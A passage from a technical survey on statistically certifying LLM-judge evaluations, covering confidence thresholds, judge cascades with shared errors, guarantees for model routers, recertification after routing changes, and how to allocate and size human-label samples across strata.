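The rule accepts more because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the disagreement rate among accepted items only on average over calibration samples and new items. With a limit of 10%, the measured average was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many individual thresholds must have given rates above the limit. The highest acceptance rate was 98%, for Qwen2.5 32B on RewardBench, but that judge disagreed with the labels on only 10.6% of all items, so the rule had to exclude few of them to meet the limit.

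Even the average guarantee can fail. The theorem assumes only that calibration and test items are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of items at every level of confidence, so no threshold can bring the error rate down to 10%. In about 11% of calibration samples (0.8^10), its ten most confident verdicts are all correct, which is enough for the rule to accept some items. A fifth of the accepted verdicts are then wrong, both in each such sample and on average across them. The rule worked in the experiments because confidence there separated right verdicts from wrong ones. With the exact bound and fixed order, this judge would pass the first threshold in at most 5% of samples.

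### When confidence orders the items badly

Choosing the best of ten or twenty answers is harder than choosing between two, and the judge has to spread its probability over more candidates. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that the judge's confidence predicts agreement less reliably as the number of candidates grows. They compared agreement rates at 20 confidence thresholds and measured the share of threshold pairs in which the higher threshold had the lower agreement rate. For Qwen2.5 72B on TL;DR, this share rose from 14% with five candidates to 34% with twenty.

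Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the evaluator finds how long a shortlist of the judge's top candidates must be to contain the human favourite about 90% of the time. In the second, the judge picks from the shortlist, and its confidence is the margin between its pick and the runner-up. The evaluator uses the exact bound and fixed order, as before, to set a threshold for this margin. With a 10% error limit at each stage, the target for overall agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

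On TL;DR with Qwen2.5 72B, the single-stage method met its target in 82% of runs with five candidates, but in only 50% with twenty. The two-stage method stayed above 90%. With ten candidates, it also accepted 64% of items, compared with 50% for the single-stage method.

The first stage's shortlist contains the human favourite with 90% probability, averaged over calibration samples and all items. The second stage's limit on wrong picks holds with high probability, but only for accepted items whose shortlist contains the favourite, and the evaluator can't tell which those are. To combine the two guarantees, Li and colleagues assume that the shortlist misses the favourite no more often among accepted items than overall. Their data support this, but an unlucky calibration sample can still make the shortlists too short. A safer way to certify the result is to fix the whole two-stage rule, count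 its disagreements among accepted items in a fresh labelled sample, and apply the exact bound once.

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to rank the judge's correct verdicts above its wrong ones. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities when prompted with different sets of annotators' example choices. With five annotators and five examples from each, using every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples takes 155 prompts per item. Training used about 3,000 extra labelled examples per dataset.

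At a target of 85% agreement, the network raised the share of successful runs from 90.8% to 94.8% on AlpacaEval with one cascade, and from 72.8% to 82.1% with another. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, success rose only from 46.9% to 51.6% and from 37.0% to 42.8%, far below the nominal 90%. The high-probability guarantee for accepted items still has to come from the threshold test, because the paper's theorem bounds how often the network ranks a pair of verdicts wrongly rather than how often it disagrees with people.

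Both papers attribute the single-stage failures to bad ordering, but the fixed-order test should be valid in any order. Li and colleagues check the target on a test set the same size as the calibration set, and sampling error in that test set explains part of the shortfall in their experiments. A threshold exactly at the edge of a valid 90% bound would meet the target on only about 82% of such test sets, which is the figure reported for five candidates.

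Success rates of 50% or less need another explanation. On HH-RLHF, one cascade that used the judges' own probabilities accepted 58.6% of items and missed the target in every run. A strict test would have stopped before accepting that many. Perhaps the searches skipped the first few thresholds, where too few items are accepted for any bound to pass. Better confidence scores still help by raising the acceptance rate, but an evaluator who sees success rates this low should check the test first and then the confidence score.

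### Looking up evidence

A judge may be unsure because it lacks a fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had judges decide whether answers to factual questions were correct. If a judge's uncertainty was above a first threshold, the system searched the web and the judge tried again with the top three results. If its uncertainty was then above a second threshold, the judge abstained.

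With Qwen3 8B as the judge and a 20% limit on errors, the acceptance rate rose from 7% to 82% on the dataset NQ-Open and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts. The search results seem to explain only part of the gain, because the acceptance rate on HotpotQA was already 57% when the researchers used the second prompt but left the search results empty.

The thresholds still kept the average error rate within the limit three months later, when most of the top search results had changed. In the main experiments, however, the "true" grade came from a small language model that compared each answer with reference answers, so the limit is on disagreement with that model. With Qwen3 14B as the judge and a 15% limit, the acceptance rate on NQ-Open was 56% when the small model supplied the true grades and zero when a correct answer had to match a reference exactly.

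When two thresholds are fixed in advance, the exact bound limits, with high probability, the error rate across all accepted items, whether or not the judge searched the web. The bound doesn't limit the error rate separately for verdicts that used a web search.

### The cost of searching many thresholds

In practice, the researchers tried every pair of thresholds on the calibration data and kept the one that accepted the most items. The guarantee for a fixed pair doesn't cover a pair chosen in this way, because the search favours pairs that were lucky in the sample. The paper also reports a version with a Bonferroni correction for all the pairs, and for Qwen3 8B with a 20% limit the acceptance rates were:

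| Dataset | Best pair, uncorrected | Corrected for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 100% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | 100% | 93% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 82% | 5% |

With 1,000 calibration items there can be a million pairs, so the correction allows each pair an error probability of 0.05 divided by a million. If the judge accepted all 1,000 items, a single pair fixed in advance could pass with an observed error rate of at most 17.8%, but with the correction the limit would be about 13.5%. Most of this correction is unnecessary, because the judge accepts nearly the same items under neighbouring pairs.

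The penalty is much smaller if the evaluator splits the labels, choosing the pair on 500 items and testing it once on the other 500, where an observed rate of about 17% is low enough. The evaluator can also fix an order for the pairs in advance and test them in that order until one fails.

With the uncorrected search, the average error rate over 100 splits stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, model and dataset. But a high-probability guarantee concerns how often individual threshold pairs exceed the limit, which these averages don't show.

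Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, study a related problem from the auditor's side. A vendor claims that at least one rule on a fixed menu accepts a share κ of items with an error rate of at most α. To refute this, the auditor has to show that every such rule fails. This needs no correction to δ, by the logic of the intersection-union test, but it does need more labels as the menu grows. If each rule can accept up to K separate ranges of the confidence score, and all of them miss the limit by at least γ, the number of labels grows roughly in proportion to

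K(1 − κ) / (κγ²)

A larger menu of rules makes it more likely that a bad rule looks good because it happens to exclude the regions where the sample contains many errors. This effect is smaller when the rules must accept nearly every item, since they can exclude little. The factor (1 − κ)/κ is 1 when rules must accept half of the items and 0.11 when they must accept 90%. In simulations with K = 4, the number of extra labels needed for the larger menu fell by a factor of 4.4 from the first case to the second. The formula does not apply to an evaluator who wants to certify only one threshold, because choosing that threshold on separate labels avoids the penalty for a larger menu.

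### Failures inside a stratum

The disagreement rate across all accepted verdicts can stay within a limit even if the judge is nearly useless in one stratum. In the running example, the judge disagrees with people on 5% of short answers, 14% of long answers and 42.5% of agent tasks, but only 9.3% overall. With enough labels, an evaluator with a 10% limit could therefore accept every verdict, including those on agent tasks. A confidence threshold would help only if the judge were less confident where it is wrong. If a transcript says "your flight is booked", the judge may have no reason to doubt it, even if no booking was made.

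Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, found the same problem in a system that answers medical exam questions. The system samples eight answers from a language model and, if they differ, retrieves evidence and tries again for up to eight rounds. On the MedQA question set, all eight answers agreed in the first round for 746 questions, and the agreed answer was wrong for 100 of them (13.4%). On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A confidence score based on agreement is at its maximum for all of these questions, so no threshold on that score can separate the correct answers from the wrong ones.

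The researchers therefore certify separate strata. The system abstains on every question where the answers never converged. Questions where they converged after a disagreement get a threshold based on the average agreement over the rounds. For the unanimous questions, the confidence score combines two other signals:

- The first is whether the conclusions of the eight written explanations support one another.
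- The second is how many of the eight answers stay the same after the system retrieves evidence against them. Wrong unanimous answers changed in 14% to 26.5% of cases, and correct ones in 3.3% to 5.5%.

Within each certified stratum, the method tests a list of thresholds with exact binomial tests, dividing δ among the thresholds and strata. The guarantee holds with high probability for the answered questions in each certified stratum if new questions in that stratum resemble its calibration questions.

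With a 15% limit on errors, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Answering all of them would also have met the limit, with 13.4% wrong, but the calibration set was too small to prove it. With more calibration data from the same kind of questions, the system could answer about 90%.

An evaluator of the assistant could use the same approach, with a 10% limit on disagreement in each of the three strata. The 15 labelled agent tasks are again too few for a certificate, so for now people would have to grade all the agent tasks.

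### The overall score of a partly accepted evaluation

A limit on disagreement among accepted verdicts does little to constrain a model's overall accuracy. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of outputs, with a disagreement rate of at most 10%, and nobody grades the rest. If the judge passes 85% of the accepted outputs, those passes are 59.5% of all outputs.

Up to 7% of all outputs could have a wrong accepted verdict, in either direction. The good outputs among the accepted ones therefore make up between 52.5% and 66.5% of the total. The ungraded 30% could all be bad or all be good. So the overall accuracy is between 0.525 and 0.965, a range of 0.44. In general, with acceptance rate a, the width is at most

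(1 − a) + 2aα

If people grade the remaining 30% of outputs and pass half of them, the range narrows to between 0.675 and 0.815, a width of 0.14. The width can be smaller in special cases. For instance, if the judge had passed every accepted output, disagreements could only lower the score, and the width would be 0.07.

Reporting the pass rate of the accepted outputs alone would avoid the wide range, but it would not estimate the pass rate of all outputs, because judges tend to decline the harder items.

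Estimating overall accuracy takes far fewer human labels if people grade only a random sample. If the judge accepts 7,000 of 10,000 outputs, grading the rest by hand takes 3,000 labels. People could instead grade 100 random outputs from the accepted group and 100 from the rest. Treating the two groups as strata, the evaluator can use plain PPI for the first and the human pass rate for the second. The usual 95% interval for overall accuracy would then be at most about 0.105 wide. This is narrower than the interval from the disagreement limit because the labels show how far false passes and false fails cancel, while the limit must allow for all the errors going one way. Collecting all 3,000 labels is worthwhile when the evaluator needs a reliable grade for every output.

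### Errors that judges share

Escalation improves accuracy only if the second judge is right where the first is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests this with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The paper compares them with three fast LLM judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

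The LLM judges usually shared the decision models' confident errors, even though the decision models work so differently. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Cascades from a decision model to an LLM judge therefore gained little. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the best cascade was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. A cascade gives the same verdict as its second judge on escalated items, so it can beat that judge only on items the first judge keeps, where the first is right and the second would have been wrong. Using the vendors' larger models as the second judge didn't help; the gain was at most 1.7 points.

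Some of these shared errors may come from the labels. On six of the seven panels with graded scales, Jev and all the LLM judges gave lower scores on average than people did, which could reflect grading conventions missing from the judges' instructions. On a set of learners' essays, the researchers averaged the human scores and rounded halves up, which raised 47% of the labels. A correction fitted to human labels could remove such a constant difference, but escalating to another judge that also scores low would leave it in place.

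Li and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about cascades. On TL;DR with ten candidates, a two-stage cascade of three Qwen models accepted 78% of items, compared with 64% for the largest model alone. Their five two-stage cascades met the 81% target in 91% to 94% of runs. Without a shortlist, the same cascades met it in 64% to 68%. In the three-model cascades, the strongest judge gave less than 30% of the accepted verdicts.

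Rao and Callison-Burch measured accuracy when the cascade has to grade every item, whereas Li and colleagues counted the items that a cascade can accept within a disagreement limit. An extra judge can raise that count even if it is not right where the others are wrong. Li and colleagues' largest Qwen model also agreed with people on 88% of the items it accepted, well above the target, which left room to accept less certain verdicts. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, the cascade's acceptance rate was within about two percentage points of GPT-4's on its own, so the cascade's main benefit was its lower cost.

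Shared errors make agreement between judges a weak substitute for human labels, but they don't invalidate a guarantee based on the cascade's disagreements with those labels. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of pass-or-fail items, and the evaluator accepts the verdicts on which they agree. If their errors are independent, only about 1.2% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. If the second judge repeats 96% of the first one's errors, about 9.7% are wrong. To find these shared errors, the evaluator needs people to grade a random sample of the accepted items, including those on which every judge is confident.

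## Evaluating systems that route queries among models

A selective judge uses a threshold to decide which verdicts to accept. A model router makes a similar decision earlier, when it chooses which model will answer a user's query, usually to save money by sending easy queries to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Many routers choose based on the query alone, before any model has answered.

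Each route is a separate stratum with its own kind of query and answering model, and the judge's error rates can vary with both. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), three judges checked answers based on retrieved documents for false claims. When GPT was the judge, 94.0% of the errors it flagged in GPT's answers were real, compared with 77.9% in Grok's. The other two judges, Grok and Gemini, were also least precise on Grok's answers. Precision partly depends on how many errors each answering model makes, so these figures alone don't give the judges' error rates.

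### A guarantee for the cheap route

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, limit how often a router makes an unsafe choice. A choice is unsafe if the cheap model gets the query wrong and the expensive model would have got it right. If both models are wrong, the choice counts as safe, because the expensive model would not have helped. The method has three steps:

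1. Train a gate on labelled queries to estimate, from the text of a query, the probability that the cheap model is a safe choice.
2. On separate labelled queries, compute the exact upper bound on the unsafe share among queries that score above each possible threshold.
3. Choose a threshold whose bound is at most α, and send queries that score above it to the cheap model.

The intended guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration samples, at most a fraction α of the queries sent to the cheap model are unsafe to send there.

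The researchers set δ = 0.10 and routed queries between Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4, which cost about 24 times as much as Mixtral. They compared the method with a threshold that only had to meet the limit on a validation set, with no safety margin. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Dataset and limit | Threshold | Sent to Mixtral | Unsafe among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 30% | Exact bound | 36.7% | 28.0% |
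| GSM8K, 30% | No margin | 59.6% | 31.7% |
| MMLU, 20% | Exact bound | 90.3% | 19.1% |
| MMLU, 20% | No margin | 92.6% | 19.6% |

These results come from a single split of the data, so they can't show how often the limits hold. The limits are also loose. On MMLU, GPT-4 was right and Mixtral was wrong on about 17% of all queries, although the reverse sometimes happened.

The order of the search weakens the guarantee. Uddin and Bauer start from the lowest threshold and take the first one that passes, which gives many thresholds a chance to pass by luck. Suppose the gate were useless and slightly more than 30% of choices were unsafe at every threshold. A threshold that kept only the seven highest-scoring queries would pass if all seven were safe, which would happen in about 8% of samples. The full calibration set would pass in nearly 10%. These two thresholds alone give an error rate of about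 17%. Starting from the strictest threshold and stopping at the first failure, as in the judge cascades of the previous section, keeps the error rate at δ. Uddin and Bauer mention this stricter search but don't use it.

They also give a quick test of whether a pair of models is worth routing between. If a share π of all queries is safe for the cheap model, the gate must send safe queries there at least

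C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

times as often as unsafe ones. For Mixtral on MMLU, C is 1.10, so even a weak gate is enough. For Code Llama 34B it is 10.9, which makes safe routing nearly impossible.

Other routers call several models on one query. *RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) and *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) limit the average chance that none of the called models is right. This guarantee does not cover the final answer the user receives. On MMLU with a 10% limit, CopRoute called three models on average, and its final answer was right 81.0% of the time. The best single model was right 81.4% of the time and cost less.

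### When a judge supplies the safety labels

Uddin and Bauer used benchmarks with answer keys. For open-ended queries, a judge often has to decide whether each answer is good. The guarantee then limits the share of choices that the judge labels unsafe, which can be far from the true share.

Suppose a developer tries a cheap model on the agent tasks in the running example. People would pass both models' outputs on 40% of tasks, only the expensive model's on 35%, only the cheap model's on 5%, and neither on 20%. The true unsafe share is therefore 35%. The judge passes 85% of good outputs and 70% of bad ones, and its errors on the two outputs are independent. It labels a choice unsafe when it fails the cheap output and passes the expensive one, which happens with probability

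0.40 × 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.70 ≈ 0.19

With enough verdicts, the method would certify a 20% limit for a route on which 35% of choices are unsafe.

A human-labelled sample from the route fixes this. The evaluator draws queries at random from those sent to the cheap model, runs the expensive model on them too, and has people grade both outputs. The second run is needed because routing logs contain only the chosen model's answer. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) discusses this gap. The exact bound then applies to the human count of unsafe choices. With 100 sampled queries, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the unsafe rate is below a 20% limit if at most 13 choices are unsafe. The evaluator can still use the judge to set the threshold, as long as the human sample is fresh.

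Grading only the cheap model's outputs needs less grading. Every unsafe choice is also a failure of the cheap model, so an upper bound on that model's failure rate is also an upper bound on the share of unsafe choices, though a looser one. To check a limit on failures, the evaluator can also use the test of Feng and colleagues, measuring the judge's error rates separately on each route.

In *RouteNLP*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) describe a system used in a company that routes queries among four models and escalates when a model is too uncertain about its answer. For generated text, the quality labels come from an automatic score of similarity to a reference answer, and the router's decisions matched human judgement in 84% to 87% of cases. The system is meant to keep inadequate answers that escape escalation below 5% of queries. However, they set each escalation threshold at roughly the 95th percentile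 of uncertainty among adequate answers, which limits how often adequate answers are escalated but not how many inadequate ones get through. The method therefore does not guarantee the 4.2% rate measured on that workload.

In an eight-week customer service pilot, two experts graded 500 randomly chosen responses and found 2.6% unacceptable. This is good evidence about the whole system but weaker evidence about each route. The most expensive tier handled 9.7% of queries, so the sample would contain about 49 of its responses. Even if all 49 were acceptable, the 95% upper bound on that route's failure rate would be 5.9%.

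### Judge errors and the apparent need for a larger model

Developers also use judges to decide whether they need a larger model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) ran four Gemma 4 models on 51,689 queries, with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model as the judge. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and MedQA, they also compared each chosen letter with the answer key (exact match).

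| Benchmark | Grading | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| MMLU | Exact match | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA | Judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA | Exact match | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

On MMLU, the judge understated the benefit of the largest model by 13 points, so a developer relying on the judge would send too few queries to that model. On MedQA, the judge overstated the benefit by 10.3 points. Garg and Sagtani attribute the overstatement to the larger models' confident, well-structured medical prose, which the judge gave full marks even when the chosen answer was wrong.

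If the judge had the same error rates for both models, the measured gain would be J times the true gain. A J of about 0.55 could explain the MMLU result. But J is never above 1, so shared error rates can't explain the MedQA result, where the judge measured a larger gain than exact match did. If exact match gives the true gain, the judge's error rates must have differed between the two models.

Exact match also has problems. It excluded answers from which the program couldn't extract a letter, 12.4% of the smallest model's MMLU answers and 5.4% of the largest model's. Counting these as wrong changes the gains to about 31 points on MMLU and 42 on MedQA, but they remain gains. A length limit also cut off 65% of MMLU answers, and the judge's instructions reserved full marks for complete answers, so some of its low scores may have been correct.

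The researchers trained three routers on the judge's labels, and all of them sent nearly every query to the smallest model. The imbalance of the labels explains this better than the judge's errors on MMLU, which the researchers suggest made it worse. The smallest model was the right choice for 79% of the training queries, and a router trained on shuffled labels behaved the same way. The training data also contained only general instructions from another dataset, Alpaca.

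### Choosing the cheapest router that passes

Developers usually compare many routers and keep the cheapest one that meets their requirements. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured how often the chosen router still meets those requirements on new queries. They set a maximum error rate on answered queries and a minimum share of queries that each router had to answer. The study covered 19 task families from RouterBench, a collection of stored model answers. For each family, they built the routers on 20% of the queries, audited them on another 20%, and tested the chosen router on the remaining 60%.

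| Rule for deploying a router | Cases with a deployment | Deployed routers that broke a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that passes the audit | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Chosen on separate data, then audited | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| Passes with a 10-point margin | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| Bootstrap bounds and a 5-point margin | 85.8% | 0.7% |
| Formal tests with Holm's correction | 78.4% | 0.1% |

Choosing the router on separate data helped less than one might expect, because the audit still compared a point estimate with the limit. A router exactly at the limit passes this check about half the time, and the cheapest routers tend to be near the limit.

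For example, suppose the limit on failures is 10%, and ten routers with a true failure rate of 12% are each audited on 200 queries. Each router has a 23% chance of showing 20 failures or fewer, which would put its observed failure rate within the limit. If the routers' results are independent, the chance that at least one passes this way is 92%. Requiring the exact 95% upper bound to be within the limit allows only 12 failures per router and reduces that chance to below 4%.

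Routers chosen with the safer bootstrap bounds cost about 2.4 times as much per query on average as the cheapest ones, though the two rules didn't always lead to deployment in the same cases. More than half of the cheapest routers' violations came only from answering too few queries. Some violations may also be noise in the test set, since the median excess was 1.9 points. Violations were no less common with routers that learn from the query's text, where 334 of 983 deployments (34%) broke a requirement.

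In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) studied how much routing could gain over always using the best single model. They tested eight small open models on 200 to 300 questions from each of four benchmarks. A perfect router, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one, would have gained an estimated 9.7 to 30.7 points. The best single model was picked on the same data, and confidence intervals that account for this have lower limits of 1.6 to 18.1 points.

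Real routers gained much less. The strongest one beat the best single model by 1.4 to 2.6 points, which is 7.5% to 14.4% of the perfect router's gain. After allowing for the choice among eleven routing policies, the lower limit for the best policy's gain was zero on all four benchmarks. This doesn't show that routing is useless, because the intervals bound each policy and each model separately, and only a gain of more than about ten points would have raised the limit above zero. An evaluator can detect much smaller gains by choosing one router on separate data and comparing it with the best single model on the same fresh questions.

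### Why a new routing rule needs a new certificate

Changing the router can invalidate an earlier calibration even if every model and the judge stay the same, because different queries now reach each route. Suppose that, in the running example, a small model writes the short answers and a large model handles long answers and agent tasks. On the large model's route, the true accuracy is 0.75, the judge's sensitivity is 0.894, and its false-positive rate is 0.433.

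The developer then moves a random four fifths of the long answers to the small model. Agent tasks now make up half of the large model's route instead of a sixth, and its true accuracy falls to 0.65. The raw score hardly changes, from 0.779 to 0.778. The score corrected with the old error rates is still 0.75, an example of the transport bias described earlier. The 95% lower bound from the old human labels is 0.67, which is also above the true accuracy. A real router would probably move the easiest long answers first, which would lower the accuracy on this route even further.

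Kasa and colleagues calibrated routers' thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. On RouterEval, a benchmark with a large pool of models, the chance that no called model was right exceeded the limit by 12 to 22 percentage points on average, depending on the method. On RouterBench, the excess was at most 1.6 points. Recalibrating on the new dataset restored the guarantee in every case. Guo and colleagues found a smaller effect when the subject matter changed, with violations rising to 8.1% against a 5% target.

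### A procedure for routed systems

An evaluator can keep the certificates valid with four steps:

1. **Log the route.** For every query, record which model answered and which versions of the router and model were in use.
2. **Label each route.** Draw a random sample from every route for human grading, with extra labels for small routes.
3. **Bound each route.** Compute simultaneous bounds and combine them with the logged shares of traffic. If the shares could change freely, only the smallest bound is safe.
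4. **Recertify after a change.** A new threshold, gate, model or prompt ends the old certificate for every route it affects.

The evaluator can sometimes recertify without a full set of new labels, by running the labelled queries through the new router and keeping the labels of those that still go to the same model. In the example, 60 of the 75 labelled long-answer queries would move to the small model and need new outputs and grades, while the other 240 labels remain usable. The large model's route would have 30 labels left, and 20 passes among them would give a 95% lower bound of 0.50. This works only if people labelled the same share of queries on every route, users' queries haven't changed, and nobody used the labels to design the new rule.

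The shortcut fails for agents if the router can switch models partway through a task. An earlier model's actions determine what the next model faces, so old logs don't contain the situations that the new rule would create. *The Replay Gap* (2026) explains that the standard statistical corrections also work poorly here, because a language model can produce so many different actions that the logs cover few of the relevant ones. The evaluator needs fresh runs of the whole task.

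Frequent recertification can also produce more false certificates. Guo and colleagues recalibrated weekly, which kept violations at 4.8% during the pilot. If an evaluator issued a separate 95% certificate every week, an average of up to 2.6 of the year's 52 certificates could be false, unless the evaluator divided δ among the weeks.

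## Collecting the human labels: where, how many, and what they measure

The evaluator in the running example divided 300 labels in proportion to the strata's weights, which left only 15 for agent tasks. That choice caused many of the weak results for agent tasks in the earlier sections. Dividing the same 300 labels differently can support much stronger claims about agent tasks.

### Four ways to divide 300 labels

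- **Proportional allocation** gives each stratum a share of the labels equal to its weight w_k.
- **Neyman allocation**, from a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, gives labels in proportion to w_k S_k. S_k = √[θ_k(1 − θ_k)] is the spread of the human grades, which is largest when half of the outputs pass. This rule minimises the variance of the overall score.
- **Equal allocation** gives every stratum the same number.
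- **The worst-stratum rule** gives labels in proportion to S_k² and ignores the weights. Every stratum then has the same standard error, so the largest one is as small as possible.

The table uses the true accuracies and human labels alone. The last column gives the exact lower bound for agent tasks if about half of the labelled ones pass, with 95% confidence that all three bounds hold together.

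| Rule | Short answers | Long answers | Agent tasks | Standard error, overall | Standard error, agent tasks | Lower bound, agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 210 | 75 | 15 | 0.0169 | 0.129 | 0.25 |
| Neyman | 165 | 108 | 27 | 0.0160 | 0.096 | 0.31 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.0184 | 0.050 | 0.39 |
| Worst-stratum | 31 | 105 | 164 | 0.0292 | 0.039 | 0.41 |

The two rules that give the most precise overall score assign almost no labels to agent tasks, because an error in a stratum with a weight of 0.05 changes the overall score by only a twentieth of its size. The worst-stratum rule nearly doubles the overall standard error and lowers the bound for short answers from 0.91 to 0.77.

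A minimum number of labels per stratum is a good compromise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes such a minimum in its allocation rule. If the evaluator reserves 60 labels for agent tasks and divides the rest by Neyman's rule, short answers get 145 and long answers 95. The overall standard error is 0.0166, still slightly lower than under proportional allocation, and the standard error for agent tasks falls by half, to 0.065.

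*An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (2025) describes a range of rules for evaluators who care about every group equally. The evaluator chooses p, and each group gets labels in proportion to S^(2p/(p+1)). With p = 1 this is Neyman's rule for equally weighted groups, and as p grows it approaches the worst-stratum rule.

If the goal is to certify each stratum against its own standard, the distance from the standard matters too. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (2026) shows that allocating labels in proportion to (S/Δ)², where Δ is the size of the effect, minimizes the largest chance of missing a real effect. With the earlier standards of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.25, the assistant's true margins are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, so the rule assigns 146, 123 and 31 labels. Agent tasks need few labels here only because their standard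 is so low. By the normal approximation, the rule raises the chance that all three strata pass a 5% test from about 36% under proportional allocation to 52%.

Choi and colleagues compared three of the rules on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, with strata based on the model's stated confidence. Over 5,000 simulated audits with 200 labels each, the root mean squared error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under ideal Neyman allocation. A simple random sample of 200 answers would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than not stratifying. Most answers fell in one or two strata, but equal allocation put most of the labels in the other strata.

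### Estimating the spread in advance

Neyman's rule needs the spread of the human grades, which the evaluator doesn't know until people have graded something. Choi and colleagues' "ideal" version used the full answer key. For real audits, they propose a pilot of ten labels per stratum. To keep the estimated spread above zero, they add half a pass and half a failure to each pilot.

Suppose the pilots in the running example have 10 passes for short answers, 8 for long answers and 5 for agent tasks. The estimated spreads are then 0.21, 0.42 and 0.50, and the remaining 270 labels divide into about 143, 103 and 24, respectively. Without the extra half pass and half failure, the short answers would have an estimated spread of zero and get none of the 270 labels.

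Averaging the pilot labels with the later ones biases the result upward when most outputs pass. A stratum whose pilot happens to contain only passes gets few further labels, so the pilot keeps a large influence on the average. A pilot with several failures leads to many more labels, which dilute it. Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by counting the pilot results only for the pilot outputs and using the later sample to represent the rest of the stratum. In a large stratum, the pilot labels then add almost nothing to precision. For an exact bound, the evaluator can apply Clopper-Pearson to the later labels alone.

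The judge's own scores can replace the pilot. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) estimates the spread in each stratum from the judge's uncertainty about each item and the variation in its predictions across items. On one dataset, human grades didn't vary at all within the five lowest-scoring strata, so moving labels to other strata was useful. The size of the gain depended on the items and the judge. If a judge gives only verdicts, this method replaces θ_k with the raw score when computing the spread. In the running example, it assigns 186, 95 and 19 labels, and the overall standard error is 0.0162, close to the ideal 0.0160. Because the judge is too lenient, the agent tasks get 19 labels instead of 27, which is another reason to set a minimum.

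An evaluator who plans to use PPI++ should allocate labels using only the part of each stratum's spread that the judge can't predict, S_k√(1 − ρ_k²). This moves labels towards strata with weak judges. The three strata then get 158, 109 and 33 of the 300 labels, and the standard error of the stratified PPI++ estimate falls from 0.0140 under proportional allocation to 0.0130.

### How many labels to collect

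With human labels alone, a 95% interval with a margin of h on each side needs about 3.84 θ(1 − θ)/h² labels. For agent tasks, a margin of 0.10 needs 96 labels and a margin of 0.05 needs 384.

To certify that a stratum with true accuracy θ exceeds a standard t, using a 5% test, the evaluator needs about

n = [ (1.645 √(t(1 − t)) + z √(θ(1 − θ))) / (θ − t) ]²

labels, where z is 0.84 for a power of 80%. For an 80% chance that all three strata pass, each test needs a power of about 93%, so z is 1.46. The standards above then require about 264 labels for short answers, 180 for long answers and 34 for agent tasks, or 478 in all. This calculation needs a guess at the true accuracies. If short answers were really at 0.93 instead of 0.95, their number would be more than twice as high.

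Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how far a judge can reduce these numbers. Let n* be the number of human labels the study would need without a judge, N the number of outputs the judge grades, and R² the squared correlation between the human grades and the predictions based on the judge (ρ² in the earlier formulas). Solving Kim's variance formula for the number of human labels gives

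n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

With n* = 200 and R² = 0.70, a study with 2,000 judge grades needs 65 human labels. With 400 judge grades it needs 93, which fits a budget of 100. Adding more judge grades can't reduce the number of human labels needed below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

An evaluator who overestimates R² will collect too few labels. If Kim's evaluator plans for an R² of 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, the 65 labels are equivalent to about 126 labels without a judge, instead of 200.

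Kim also considers two equal strata with R² values of 0.8 and 0.3. Labelling both at the same rate takes about 101 human labels. The best division achieves the same precision with 94, 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second, which saves only 7%. A poor division, which labels the reliable stratum more than three times as heavily as the unreliable one, needs 195. The largest saving over a uniform rate in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%, with R² values of 0.8 and 0.1. These calculations assume that human grades vary equally in both strata.

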